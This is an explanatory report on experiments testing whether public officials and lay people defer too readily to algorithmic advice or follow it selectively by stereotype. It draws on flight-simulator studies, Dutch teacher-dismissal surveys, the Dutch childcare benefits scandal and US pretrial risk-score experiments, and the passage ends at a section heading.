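# Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence among public officials

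## What are automation bias and selective adherence, and how are they tested?

Public authorities in many countries now give their staff algorithmic advice, meaning a score, prediction or recommendation that software produces for a person who makes the final decision. Judges in the United States see risk scores for defendants, police forces in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany use predictive software, and similar tools are used in welfare, immigration and education. In this report, an "official" is anyone who makes decisions for a public authority in these fields, including civil servants, caseworkers, police officers and judges. Many of them are what public administration scholars call street-level bureaucrats, who deal with citizens directly and have discretion over individual cases. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how officials respond to algorithmic advice when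 it is wrong.

Sarah Wysocki's employer dismissed her from her job as a teacher in the United States because an algorithm gave her a low score, despite her record and reputation as a good teacher. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports a series of Dutch experiments modelled on her case. The dismissal alone does not show why the people who decided followed the score. They may have trusted it because a computer produced it, or because it fit doubts they already had about her. They might also have followed the same score if a human inspector had given it.

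Automation bias is undue deference to an automated aid, either despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Selective adherence is a narrower failing, in which decision-makers follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned or a view they already held. People generally give more weight to information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and selective adherence is this tendency applied to advice. Following a good adviser is sensible, so an experiment can show that deference is undue only if respondents had an accessible reason to doubt the advice, as the school official had in the personnel file.

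Psychologists sort the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker stops a benefit because the software flags fraud, although the bank statements in the file show none. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automated aid gave no alert, as when a caseworker overlooks signs of neglect in a child's file because the software raised no flag.

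An override is a decision that departs from the advice, and it can also be a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), describe algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias, where people discard an algorithm in favour of their own judgement despite evidence for relying on it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), identify task type and level of automation as the two features that indicate which tendency will prevail.

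Many laws require that a person be able to review, correct or reject an automated system's output. These human oversight mandates are based on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green reviewed the research and concluded that people typically misjudge when and how to depart from algorithmic recommendations.

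### The flight simulator

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and others at NASA's Ames Research Center to study the concern that automated cockpit aids that prevent old errors might create new ones. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulator with and without such an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design in detail.

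Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted.

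Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events it did not flag. Students without an aid, who had to watch the instruments throughout, missed 0.18 (3 per cent) of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65 per cent) of its six wrong recommendations, even though they had the correct reading in front of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

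The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it averaged 83 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, against 72 for students without it, and 88.7 against 83.7 over all 100 events. Heavy reliance on a good aid can therefore raise the total score while causing a cluster of avoidable errors. Any authority that introduces such an aid faces the same trade-off, and in public administration each avoidable error affects a particular person.

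The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it correctly flagged 94 per cent of events, so blind faith does not explain their behaviour. But errors of both kinds were more common among students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate, and among those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the monitoring.

In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify each recommendation did not help, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside it on the screen. A lesson about the two kinds of error lowered errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

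Results for trained pilots carry more weight than those for students, who have little to lose in a laboratory. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in one simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco shut down an engine after a false fire alert. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The magazine does not give the number of pilots, which may have been small.

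How far this carries over to a government office is uncertain. A pilot watches several displays at once and has seconds to react, while an official with a case file usually has longer and faces one decision at a time. Participants also knew that the gauges in the simulator were always right, whereas a personnel file is another person's opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI support, including medical diagnosis, but its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. People also have prior opinions about most public decisions, but not about whether a gauge should be in the red.

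### Reasoning towards a welcome answer

Political psychologists have studied how prior opinions affect reasoning for decades, under the name of motivated reasoning. The theory holds that people reason toward a goal, which is sometimes an accurate answer and sometimes a particular one. When they want a particular answer, they accept evidence that supports it and find fault with the rest. Most experiments on the theory used ordinary citizens, but Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested it on public officeholders.

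The researchers invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors first answered three questions on whether public bodies or private firms provide public services better, a long-running dispute in Danish local politics, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale. Later in the questionnaire, some councillors saw a table of invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. In one version, the public school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, while the private school had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The private school did better, with 84 per cent satisfied against 77, but readers had to work out the percentages to see this because the public school had more satisfied parents in total. Another version swapped the figures so that the public school did better. Some councillors saw the same numbers under the neutral names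 "school A" and "school B". A parallel experiment used road maintenance contractors.

When the suppliers had neutral names, between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors picked the better one, and their political attitudes made no significant difference. When the suppliers were labelled "public" and "private", the estimated share of correct answers was between 84 and 98 per cent among councillors whose views the figures supported most, and between 38 and 61 per cent among those whose views the figures contradicted most. Three of the four statistical tests supported this pattern, and the fourth was inconclusive but in the same direction. A comparison sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar if slightly weaker pattern, so experience in office did not protect the councillors from this bias.

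More evidence did not reduce the bias either. In a further experiment, researchers gave councillors one, three or five lines of figures about rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors at the two ends of the attitude scale grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five, mostly because councillors whose attitudes the figures supported read them more accurately. The increase was statistically clear only when the private provider did better, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the labels.

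These councillors all read a table rather than receiving advice from a computer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc applied the same reasoning to algorithms. They expected decision-makers who welcome statistics that confirm their beliefs, and find fault with those that don't, to treat the output of software in the same way.

### Why the two ideas predict different things

Psychologists trace automation bias to two sources, a belief that machines are better than people at the task and a reluctance to do mental work that someone or something else has already done. An official who trusts the program, or wants to get through a pile of files, has as much reason to accept a high score as a low one. Research on automation therefore implies that officials will defer to advice whatever it says, whereas motivated reasoning implies that they will defer to advice they welcome and scrutinize advice they don't.

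A hypothetical example shows how automation bias and selective adherence differ in practice. Suppose a program wrongly flags 200 honest benefit claimants as fraudsters, 100 from an ethnic minority that many people distrust and 100 from the majority. If officials follow 60 per cent of the flags for both groups, 60 people in each group lose their benefits. If they follow 80 per cent of the flags on minority claimants and 40 per cent of the others, the total is still 120, but minority claimants lose their benefits twice as often as majority claimants. A researcher who measured only average adherence would find 60 per cent in both cases and miss the discrimination that human review added to the program's mistakes in the second.

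To detect selective adherence, an experimenter has to vary how well the advice fits the official's existing views. One way is to change the person in the case, for instance by using a name that suggests a minority background. Another is to compare congruent advice, which agrees with the official's own professional judgement, with incongruent advice, which disagrees with it. Selective adherence would show up as a difference in adherence rates between the two versions, and pure automation bias as a high rate in both.

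Both biases may occur together, because officials could defer too much in general and still defer most when they welcome the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest why software might make selective adherence worse. Earlier work on automation describes a "moral buffer", a sense that the machine is in charge and the person is less responsible. A score that looks neutral could then give officials with a latent prejudice a respectable reason to act on that prejudice.

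Officials who follow congruent advice more often than incongruent advice are not always biased, however. An experienced detective can reasonably be more confident when the software agrees with her own reading of a case, because she then has two sources that support the same conclusion. The same problem arose in Baekgaard and colleagues' study of councillors, since someone with good grounds to think that private schools do better may reasonably discount one table that shows the opposite. The researchers thought this explanation less likely, because they had asked respondents to judge by the table alone and the table had one right answer, but they could not exclude it. Officials' everyday decisions seldom have a known right answer, which makes bias harder to identify. Prior knowledge is a weaker defence for relying on stereotypes, because an official who has read a teacher's file learns nothing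 more about her work from her surname.

### What to compare the decision with

Most of the evidence on officials comes from survey experiments. Respondents decide an invented case, called a vignette, and the researcher randomly varies some of its details. The groups that see different versions should otherwise be alike, so a difference between their decisions that is too large to be chance must come from the detail that varied. However, respondents know that nobody will lose a job or a benefit over their answers. Researchers have measured the effect of advice in these experiments in three ways, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from the choice of measure.

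The simplest comparison is a no-advice condition, in which a group decides the same case without any advice. The group without an aid in the flight simulator served as this comparison for errors of omission. A no-advice condition measures the full effect of the advice on decisions, which is what matters to the person whose case it is, but it cannot show whether the effect depends on the advice coming from a computer. In earlier American experiments on pretrial risk scores, one group saw a score and another did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that a number from any professional might have had the same influence. Those experiments also lacked contrary evidence that would make following the score unreasonable, so they could not show that the deference was undue.

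A human-expert comparison deals with the first objection. Some respondents receive the same advice, with the same number and the same claim to accuracy, but the researcher attributes it to a human expert instead of an algorithm. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the word "algorithm". This design doesn't show how much people relied on the advice at all. If the two groups behave alike, respondents may have followed both advisers blindly or ignored them both, and researchers can tell these apart only by comparing the level of adherence with a no-advice condition.

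Researchers can also compare each person's answers before and after advice. Respondents first decide alone, then see the advice, then confirm or change their answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI support in pathology, medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent. Over 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. In 29 of these cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. A comparison between groups could not have separated the helpful switches from the harmful ones so directly. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so 7 per cent understates how often experts switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong.

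Some experiments combine several comparisons. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, the cadets usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In some rounds they were told that their team could not reach them, and they got no advice. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

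Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For the public the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent, and chance could explain both differences. Wrong advice from the AI misled the public more often than the cadets. In rounds where the features of the aircraft were clear enough to check, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

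Those percentages again cover all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates rose to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The same experiment therefore has two headline figures for automation bias, one double the other. It is unclear whether the cadets' training explains their lower rate, since they also differ from the public in background and answered three years later.

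Comparing people's answers before and after they receive advice has limitations. Some people would change their minds on a second look even without advice, and Kahn and colleagues could not measure how many, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise. For the same reason, they could not detect errors of omission. People in this design also have to answer before they see the advice, which may make them more stubborn than an official who finds the score on the first page of a file.

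### A worked example

Suppose 900 officials decide the same invented case, in which the file clearly supports one answer. A group of 300 gets wrong advice from an algorithm, another 300 get the same wrong advice from a human expert, and the remaining 300 get no advice. Some officials in every group make the wrong decision.

| Group | Wrong decisions | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from an algorithm | 90 of 300 | 30% | 90 / 210 = 0.43 |
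| Same advice from a human expert | 84 of 300 | 28% | 84 / 216 = 0.39 |
| No advice | 30 of 300 | 10% | 30 / 270 = 0.11 |

The algorithm label adds 2 percentage points (30 minus 28). Wrong advice from the algorithm adds 20 points (30 minus 10), 18 of which would also have appeared with a human adviser. One researcher could correctly report "no automation bias" from these data, in the sense that officials trusted the algorithm no more than a person, and another could correctly report heavy reliance on bad advice. The 20-point effect matters most to a claimant whom the program has wrongly flagged, while the 2-point effect matters most to a government choosing between software and consultants of equal accuracy.

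Published studies often report such results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. Here the ratio for algorithm against human expert is 1.10 (0.43 / 0.39, calculated from the unrounded odds). For algorithm against no advice it is 3.86, although 30 per cent is only three times 10 per cent, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

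With only 300 people in each group, luck would move these figures if somebody repeated the experiment. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers build it so that, over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For an odds ratio the usual calculation starts from the natural logarithm of the ratio, here 0.10. Its standard error, a measure of the play of chance, is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

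√(1/90 + 1/210 + 1/84 + 1/216) = 0.18

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.35. Subtracting this from 0.10 and adding it to 0.10, then reversing the logarithm, gives an interval from 0.77 to 1.57. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with the label having no effect, but also with it raising the odds of a wrong decision by half. The same steps for the algorithm versus no advice give an interval from 2.5 to 6.1, which is well above 1.

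"No significant difference" means that an experiment did not detect an effect, and a small experiment can miss a real one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 28 and 30 per cent, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 people in each group. The suspicion that algorithms make selective adherence worse is even harder to test, because it requires comparing two gaps, one under algorithmic advice and one under human advice, and chance affects both. In the first of their Dutch experiments, on teachers' contracts, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's among 605 people and found an odds ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.58.

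## Do officials follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their experiment on teachers' contracts three times, twice with Dutch citizens in February and March 2020 and once with Dutch civil servants in February 2021. The citizens followed an algorithm about as often as they did a human expert, and the civil servants followed it less often than the expert. None of the three studies found the extra deference to software that research on automation predicts. How much this counts against automation bias depends on the design, the size of the groups and when the civil servants answered.

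### The teacher-contract experiment

Respondents took the part of a Dutch school board that had to dismiss one of three teachers. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's performance. The researchers told them the scores were 95 per cent accurate. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had.

The researchers never gave the lowest score to the teacher with the worst evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted. In an invented example, Teacher A has a good evaluation but a score of 4, Teacher B has a poor evaluation and a score of 6, and Teacher C has a fair evaluation and a score of 8. A respondent who dismisses A follows the score, while one who dismisses B follows the evaluation. The main outcome is how many respondents chose the teacher with the lowest score.

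A respondent who lets A go has deferred to the score despite contrary evidence. The experiment could not test whether people would look for such evidence themselves, because every respondent received the evaluations along with the scores. Officials at work often have to open a file or make a phone call to find out that a score is doubtful, and some will not do so.

The consultants serve as the human-expert comparison. The studies of March 2020 and February 2021 also varied a teacher's name to test selective adherence.

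### What the three studies found

| Study | Respondents | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.15 (about 0.75 to 1.8) |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (about 0.34 to 0.84) |

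The odds ratio for Study 2 and the approximate intervals were calculated from the percentages, assuming the algorithm and consultant groups were equal in size.

Among citizens, the algorithm label made a difference of less than half a percentage point in February 2020 and 1.3 points in the opposite direction in March. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Among civil servants, the difference was 3.8 points (p = .006), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about six times in 1,000 if the label had no effect.

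The odds ratio of 0.54 corresponds to a small absolute difference, because more than nine in ten civil servants rejected the lowest score whichever source it came from. Assuming equal groups of about 670, about 32 civil servants followed the algorithm and about 58 followed the consultants.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which software played a part. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines this as a system that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Staff then checked high-scoring applications by hand. The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford.

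The model's criteria included nationality and income. Amnesty's researchers found that it contained the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores as a result, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The tax authority acknowledged to Dutch news organisations that low incomes had raised the risk score since at least March 2016, NL Times reported. The model was a machine learning system that derived warning signs from data, so it could score poorer parents as higher risk without an official writing a rule to do so.

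The tax authority also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have removed in 2014. In May 2018 its system still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to findings that the Dutch data protection authority published in July 2020 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper".

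A parliamentary inquiry then found that algorithms had played a key part in the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros later that year, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

Manual checks did not protect the parents in this scandal, but that does not show that the staff who carried out the checks had automation bias. They may have distrusted the same parents without any software. WTOP also reports on a separate case about an unlawful list of suspected fraudsters, where an internal investigation found that the tax office had instructed staff to judge fraud risk by people's nationality and appearance. An official who follows such an instruction discriminates with or without a score. Showing automation bias would require evidence that staff accepted flags they would have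 rejected from a colleague, or that they would not have suspected these parents without a flag.

### Did the scandal change the civil servants' answers?

Civil servants had good reason to distrust algorithms when they were surveyed in February 2021. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, official investigations had found by early 2021 that a self-learning algorithm used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Much of the detail was already public, although Amnesty's report on the model came out eight months after the survey and so could not have influenced the answers.

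Research on algorithm aversion also makes a reaction to the scandal plausible. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The scandal gave Dutch officials a public example of software making serious mistakes, and it may have reduced their trust in algorithms more than their trust in consultants.

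Among civil servants who were unfamiliar with the use of algorithms by public bodies, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants. This difference was not statistically significant and was half the size of the gap in the full sample. Because 4.8 per cent of all civil servants followed the algorithm, the rate among those who did know about public algorithms must have been lower than that. This is what one would expect if knowledge of the scandal made people wary, though it is only a partial check.

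It is weak support, though. A subgroup is smaller than the full sample, so a gap of the same size is less likely to reach significance. The researchers also could not assign familiarity at random. Officials who know about public algorithms may work in different departments or have more education than those who don't, and either could affect how they treat a score.

The civil servants and the citizens had different occupations and answered at different times. If the groups in each study were equal in size, the gap between the civil servants' odds ratio and the combined ratio for the two citizen studies is larger than chance would usually produce (p of about .01). The cause could be the scandal or something about civil servants, such as greater experience with personnel files. The scandal was already public when the citizens answered, since a junior finance minister had resigned over it in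 December 2019. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same case to citizens and officials at the same time.

If the scandal explains the result, the result may be temporary. The Dutch data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Officials' wariness may have faded along with the news coverage, even though government agencies continued to use such algorithms.

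### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

The two citizen studies may have been too small to detect a real difference. The power calculation for Study 1, which estimated how many respondents it needed, assumed that about 30 per cent would follow the score, but only about 12 per cent did.

A study with a low baseline can detect only effects that are large in proportion to it. With about 300 people in each group and a baseline of 30 per cent, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to about 41 per cent, an increase of a little over a third. With a baseline of 12 per cent, the share must rise to about 20 per cent, an increase of two-thirds, for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. A smaller rise, such as from 12 to 16 per cent, would probably have gone unnoticed, although it would mean that a third more people lost their jobs because of a wrong score.

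The interval for Study 1, an odds ratio of 0.58 to 1.58, leads to the same conclusion. Given the consultants' 11.9 per cent, the data are compatible with anywhere from about 7 to about 18 per cent of officials following an algorithm. At the upper end, replacing consultants with an equally accurate algorithm would cause about 570 more wrong dismissals for every 10,000 wrong scores.

Pooling the two citizen studies narrows the range only slightly. The combined odds ratio is about 1.07, with an interval from roughly 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5 per cent of people follow a consultant's score, between about 8 and 15 per cent might follow an algorithm's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's data therefore make it unlikely that the label has a very large effect on citizens, but a moderate effect remains possible.

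The civil-servant study's whole interval lies below 1, which excludes the effect that automation research predicts, at least for these respondents at that time. This study is the clearest evidence that officials do not defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but it is also the study that a national scandal is most likely to have affected.

### How much did the score matter at all?

The studies lacked a no-advice condition, so they cannot show how many respondents would have chosen the teacher with the lowest score without seeing any scores. Some people may have read the evaluations differently from the researchers, and others may have paid little attention. If a third of citizens had picked at random among the three teachers, about 11 per cent of all citizens would have chosen the one with the lowest score for that reason alone. Carelessness that widespread is unlikely, but any amount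 would inflate the apparent influence of the scores.

Even if nobody would have let that teacher go without the scores, the algorithm's score raised the share of participants who did so by at most 11.5 percentage points in Study 1 and 4.8 points among civil servants. By comparison, the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed about 65 per cent of the aid's wrong recommendations. The finding that participants deferred little to either adviser is firmer than the finding of no difference between the advisers, because it does not depend on the power of the studies.

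Adherence to the score is low partly because respondents could weigh it against a written evaluation, which, unlike a gauge, is itself human advice. Respondents in the algorithm group had to choose between a person's text and a program's number, while in the consultant group both came from people. Respondents who dismissed the score did not necessarily examine the case independently. They may have believed one adviser over another, perhaps because a description of a teacher's work is easier to weigh than a figure out of ten.

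A strong preference for the written text could also hide an effect of the algorithm label. Nearly nine in ten people disregarded the score whoever produced it, so the label could change few decisions. The source would have more room to affect decisions if the evaluations were milder, with the lowest-scoring teacher having a mediocre record instead of a clearly better one. That version would also be closer to many official decisions, since case files are often ambiguous.

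### Was it a mistake to reject the score?

The case has no correct answer, so it is harder to call either choice a bias. The researchers treat the evaluation as evidence against the score, but they also told respondents that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. A respondent who believed this had good reason to follow the score.

A calculation shows how good. Suppose that before seeing anything, a board thinks that each of the three teachers is equally likely to be the weakest. Suppose also that the lowest score identifies the weakest teacher 95 per cent of the time, and falls on each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time. The written evaluation is less reliable and identifies the weakest teacher 80 per cent of the time, with a 10 per cent chance of pointing to each of the others. The two make their errors independently. The score now points to Teacher A and the evaluation to Teacher B.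 The probability of this combination is

- 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 if A is the weakest;
- 0.025 × 0.80 = 0.020 if B is the weakest;
- 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.0025 if C is the weakest.

These add up to 0.1175, so the probability that A is the weakest is 0.095 / 0.1175, or about 81 per cent, against 17 per cent for B. On these assumptions, the board should let A go. Choosing B would be better only if the evaluation were more than 95 per cent accurate.

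On this reading, most respondents relied on the score too little, and the 11 per cent who followed it were right. But respondents had reason not to take the 95 per cent figure literally. Calling a score from 1 to 10 "95 per cent accurate" does not make clear what counts as a correct score, and an average over many teachers may not hold for a particular teacher. A school board may also have to defend a dismissal with reasons, which it can draw from an evaluation but not from a number alone.

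The experiment cannot settle which reading is right, so it does not show that respondents caught an error, which limits its contribution to the debate on human oversight. Respondents who reject a wrong score because they dislike scores would reject a correct one just as quickly. Only an experiment with a known right answer can show whether reviewers distinguish wrong scores from correct ones.

Comparing the algorithm with the consultants avoids much of this difficulty, because both were presented as equally accurate. In the civil-servant study, participants gave that accuracy claim less weight when the scores came from software. This is mild algorithm aversion, although someone who had just read about the tax authority might reasonably doubt an accuracy figure for government software.

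### Why the results differ from aviation

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the contrast with aviation mainly to experience. Pilots use automated aids every day and learn to rely on them because the aids are usually right. Few people in the Netherlands had used a reliable algorithm to assess staff. Even the students in the simulator, who were not pilots, had some chance to learn to rely on their aid, since it was right most of the time. A respondent in the teacher experiment made a single decision and never found out whether the score was accurate.

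Participants in the survey also had little reason to defer to the algorithm. They had not seen the program succeed, so they had less reason to believe it was better than people, and they only had to read about three teachers, so there was little mental work to avoid. In contrast, an official with 80 files to finish by Friday saves hours by accepting the scores.

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward found in 2022 that respondents trusted algorithmic risk assessments in criminal justice more than those of human experts, even when told that algorithms did no better than lay people at the task. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this pattern and did not find it. Inexperience cannot fully explain the difference, because the respondents who trusted the algorithms did not have long experience of the tools either. The absence of strong contrary evidence may matter as much as experience, since people can act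 on a general belief that computers are good at prediction when nothing in the file contradicts a score.

In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, people changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. This is closer to the Dutch result, although the experiment does not replicate the Dutch design. The similarity suggests that the source of the advice can make little difference even when people have almost no time to think, but participants in both experiments were using an unfamiliar tool unrelated to anyone's job.

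Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do not rule out automation bias in government, and they warn that it may become more common as officials get used to algorithmic advice and come to trust it with repeated use. A single survey cannot test this. Researchers would have to give one group of officials a mostly accurate tool for weeks and another group a comparable human adviser, then include a few wrong recommendations among the correct ones. Skitka and colleagues did something similar with their unreliable aid in about an hour of simulated flight, but a study in a government office would need far longer because officials often learn only months later, if at all, whether a recommendation was right.

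## Do officials follow advice more readily when it fits an ethnic stereotype?

Respondents in the Dutch teacher experiment treated software and consultants much alike, but an average over all cases can hide unequal treatment of the people concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's surname to test whether a low score counted for more when the teacher seemed to belong to an ethnic minority. It seemed to count for more among citizens, but it counted for less among civil servants. Earlier American experiments about criminal defendants had found signs of uneven treatment, using a design that avoids one of the Dutch study's main problems.

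### Risk scores for black and white defendants

After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and many courts give the judge a score that predicts the risk of release. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how lay people use such a score. They built a scoring program from the records of 47,141 released defendants. The program used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear in court, but not race or gender. It was about as accurate as the tools that American courts use.

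In June 2018, 554 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read short profiles of 25 real defendants. They estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again before trial, in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles gave the defendant's race and gender, which a judge would also see. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw the program's prediction. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do and paid a bonus of up to two dollars for accurate estimates.

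Participants with and without the score judged the same 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people from their unaided view. For each defendant they calculated

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people without the score, t is the average estimate of people with it, and r is the score itself. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, the score is 40 per cent, and people with the score settle on 37, its influence is 7/10, or 0.7. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

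The score's average influence was 0.61, so participants gave it somewhat more weight than their own judgement. When the score was lower than their unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, participants moved further towards it for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54, p = .02). Green and Chen call this a "disparate interaction", meaning a use of the score that leads people to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

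In practice the difference was small. Where the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and chance could explain that gap (p = .076). The gap was clearer when the researchers counted every estimate separately (p = .003), but that method treats several people's estimates of one defendant as independent evidence when they are not quite independent. The difference came almost entirely from cases where the score and the unaided estimate were about 10 points apart.

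Green and Chen also found that participants chose a higher risk than the program for 30.0 per cent of black defendants and 22.0 per cent of white defendants, and a lower risk for 29.2 per cent of black defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants. A defendant's race had no significant relationship with these departures once the researchers took criminal records and other characteristics into account. Participants raised the estimate for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and black defendants in the data had more of all three on average. The program had already counted these factors, so participants counted them twice, which can disadvantage a minority even when reviewers don't react to race.

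Race remained significant in the analysis of influence, but Green and Chen did not assign it at random. The profiles came from real defendants, and the black and white defendants differed in many ways. Statistical adjustment can remove the differences the researchers recorded, though not necessarily in full.

The score did not harm black defendants overall. It lowered the share of harmless defendants whom participants wrongly rated as high-risk from 17.7 to 14.8 per cent. The program alone achieved 10.1 per cent, and relative to that, the improvement was about the same for both races. But participants with the score still wrongly rated about 18.3 per cent of harmless black defendants as high-risk, compared with 9.0 per cent of harmless white ones. They also could not tell how accurate the program had been on the defendants they saw, and those who felt more confident performed slightly worse.

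### Does the way people see the score matter?

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, repeated the experiment in March 2019 with 1,156 participants, who each judged 40 defendants. One group saw no score and another saw only the number. The remaining groups saw the score in one of four ways: prefilled as the default answer, only after making their own estimate, with an explanation, or followed by feedback on what the defendant had actually done.

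In all five groups that saw a score, a higher score had more influence on estimates for black defendants than for white ones, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Among participants shown the plain number, the influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38, much larger than in the first experiment. The gap was just as large among participants who learned the outcome of each case. It was smallest, at 0.07, among those who made their own estimate before seeing the score.

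Part of that reduction may come from how bias was measured. The researchers compared each answer in the group that estimated first with the same person's earlier answer, and compared answers in the other groups with the average of people who never saw a score. Participants who were already harsher on black defendants in their first estimate would therefore show less bias in their second. But the gap in departures from the score, which does not depend on this comparison, also fell, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. Making an estimate before seeing the score therefore probably does reduce uneven use of it, at least among lay people.

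Neither experiment asked anyone to release or detain a defendant. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many government decisions weigh reducing risk against other goals, so a better prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Judges also have more experience with defendants than online workers do and may trust their own judgement more, which could weaken the effect of a score. But they also see the defendant's name and face, which could strengthen any effect of race.

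### A Dutch or a Moroccan-Dutch surname

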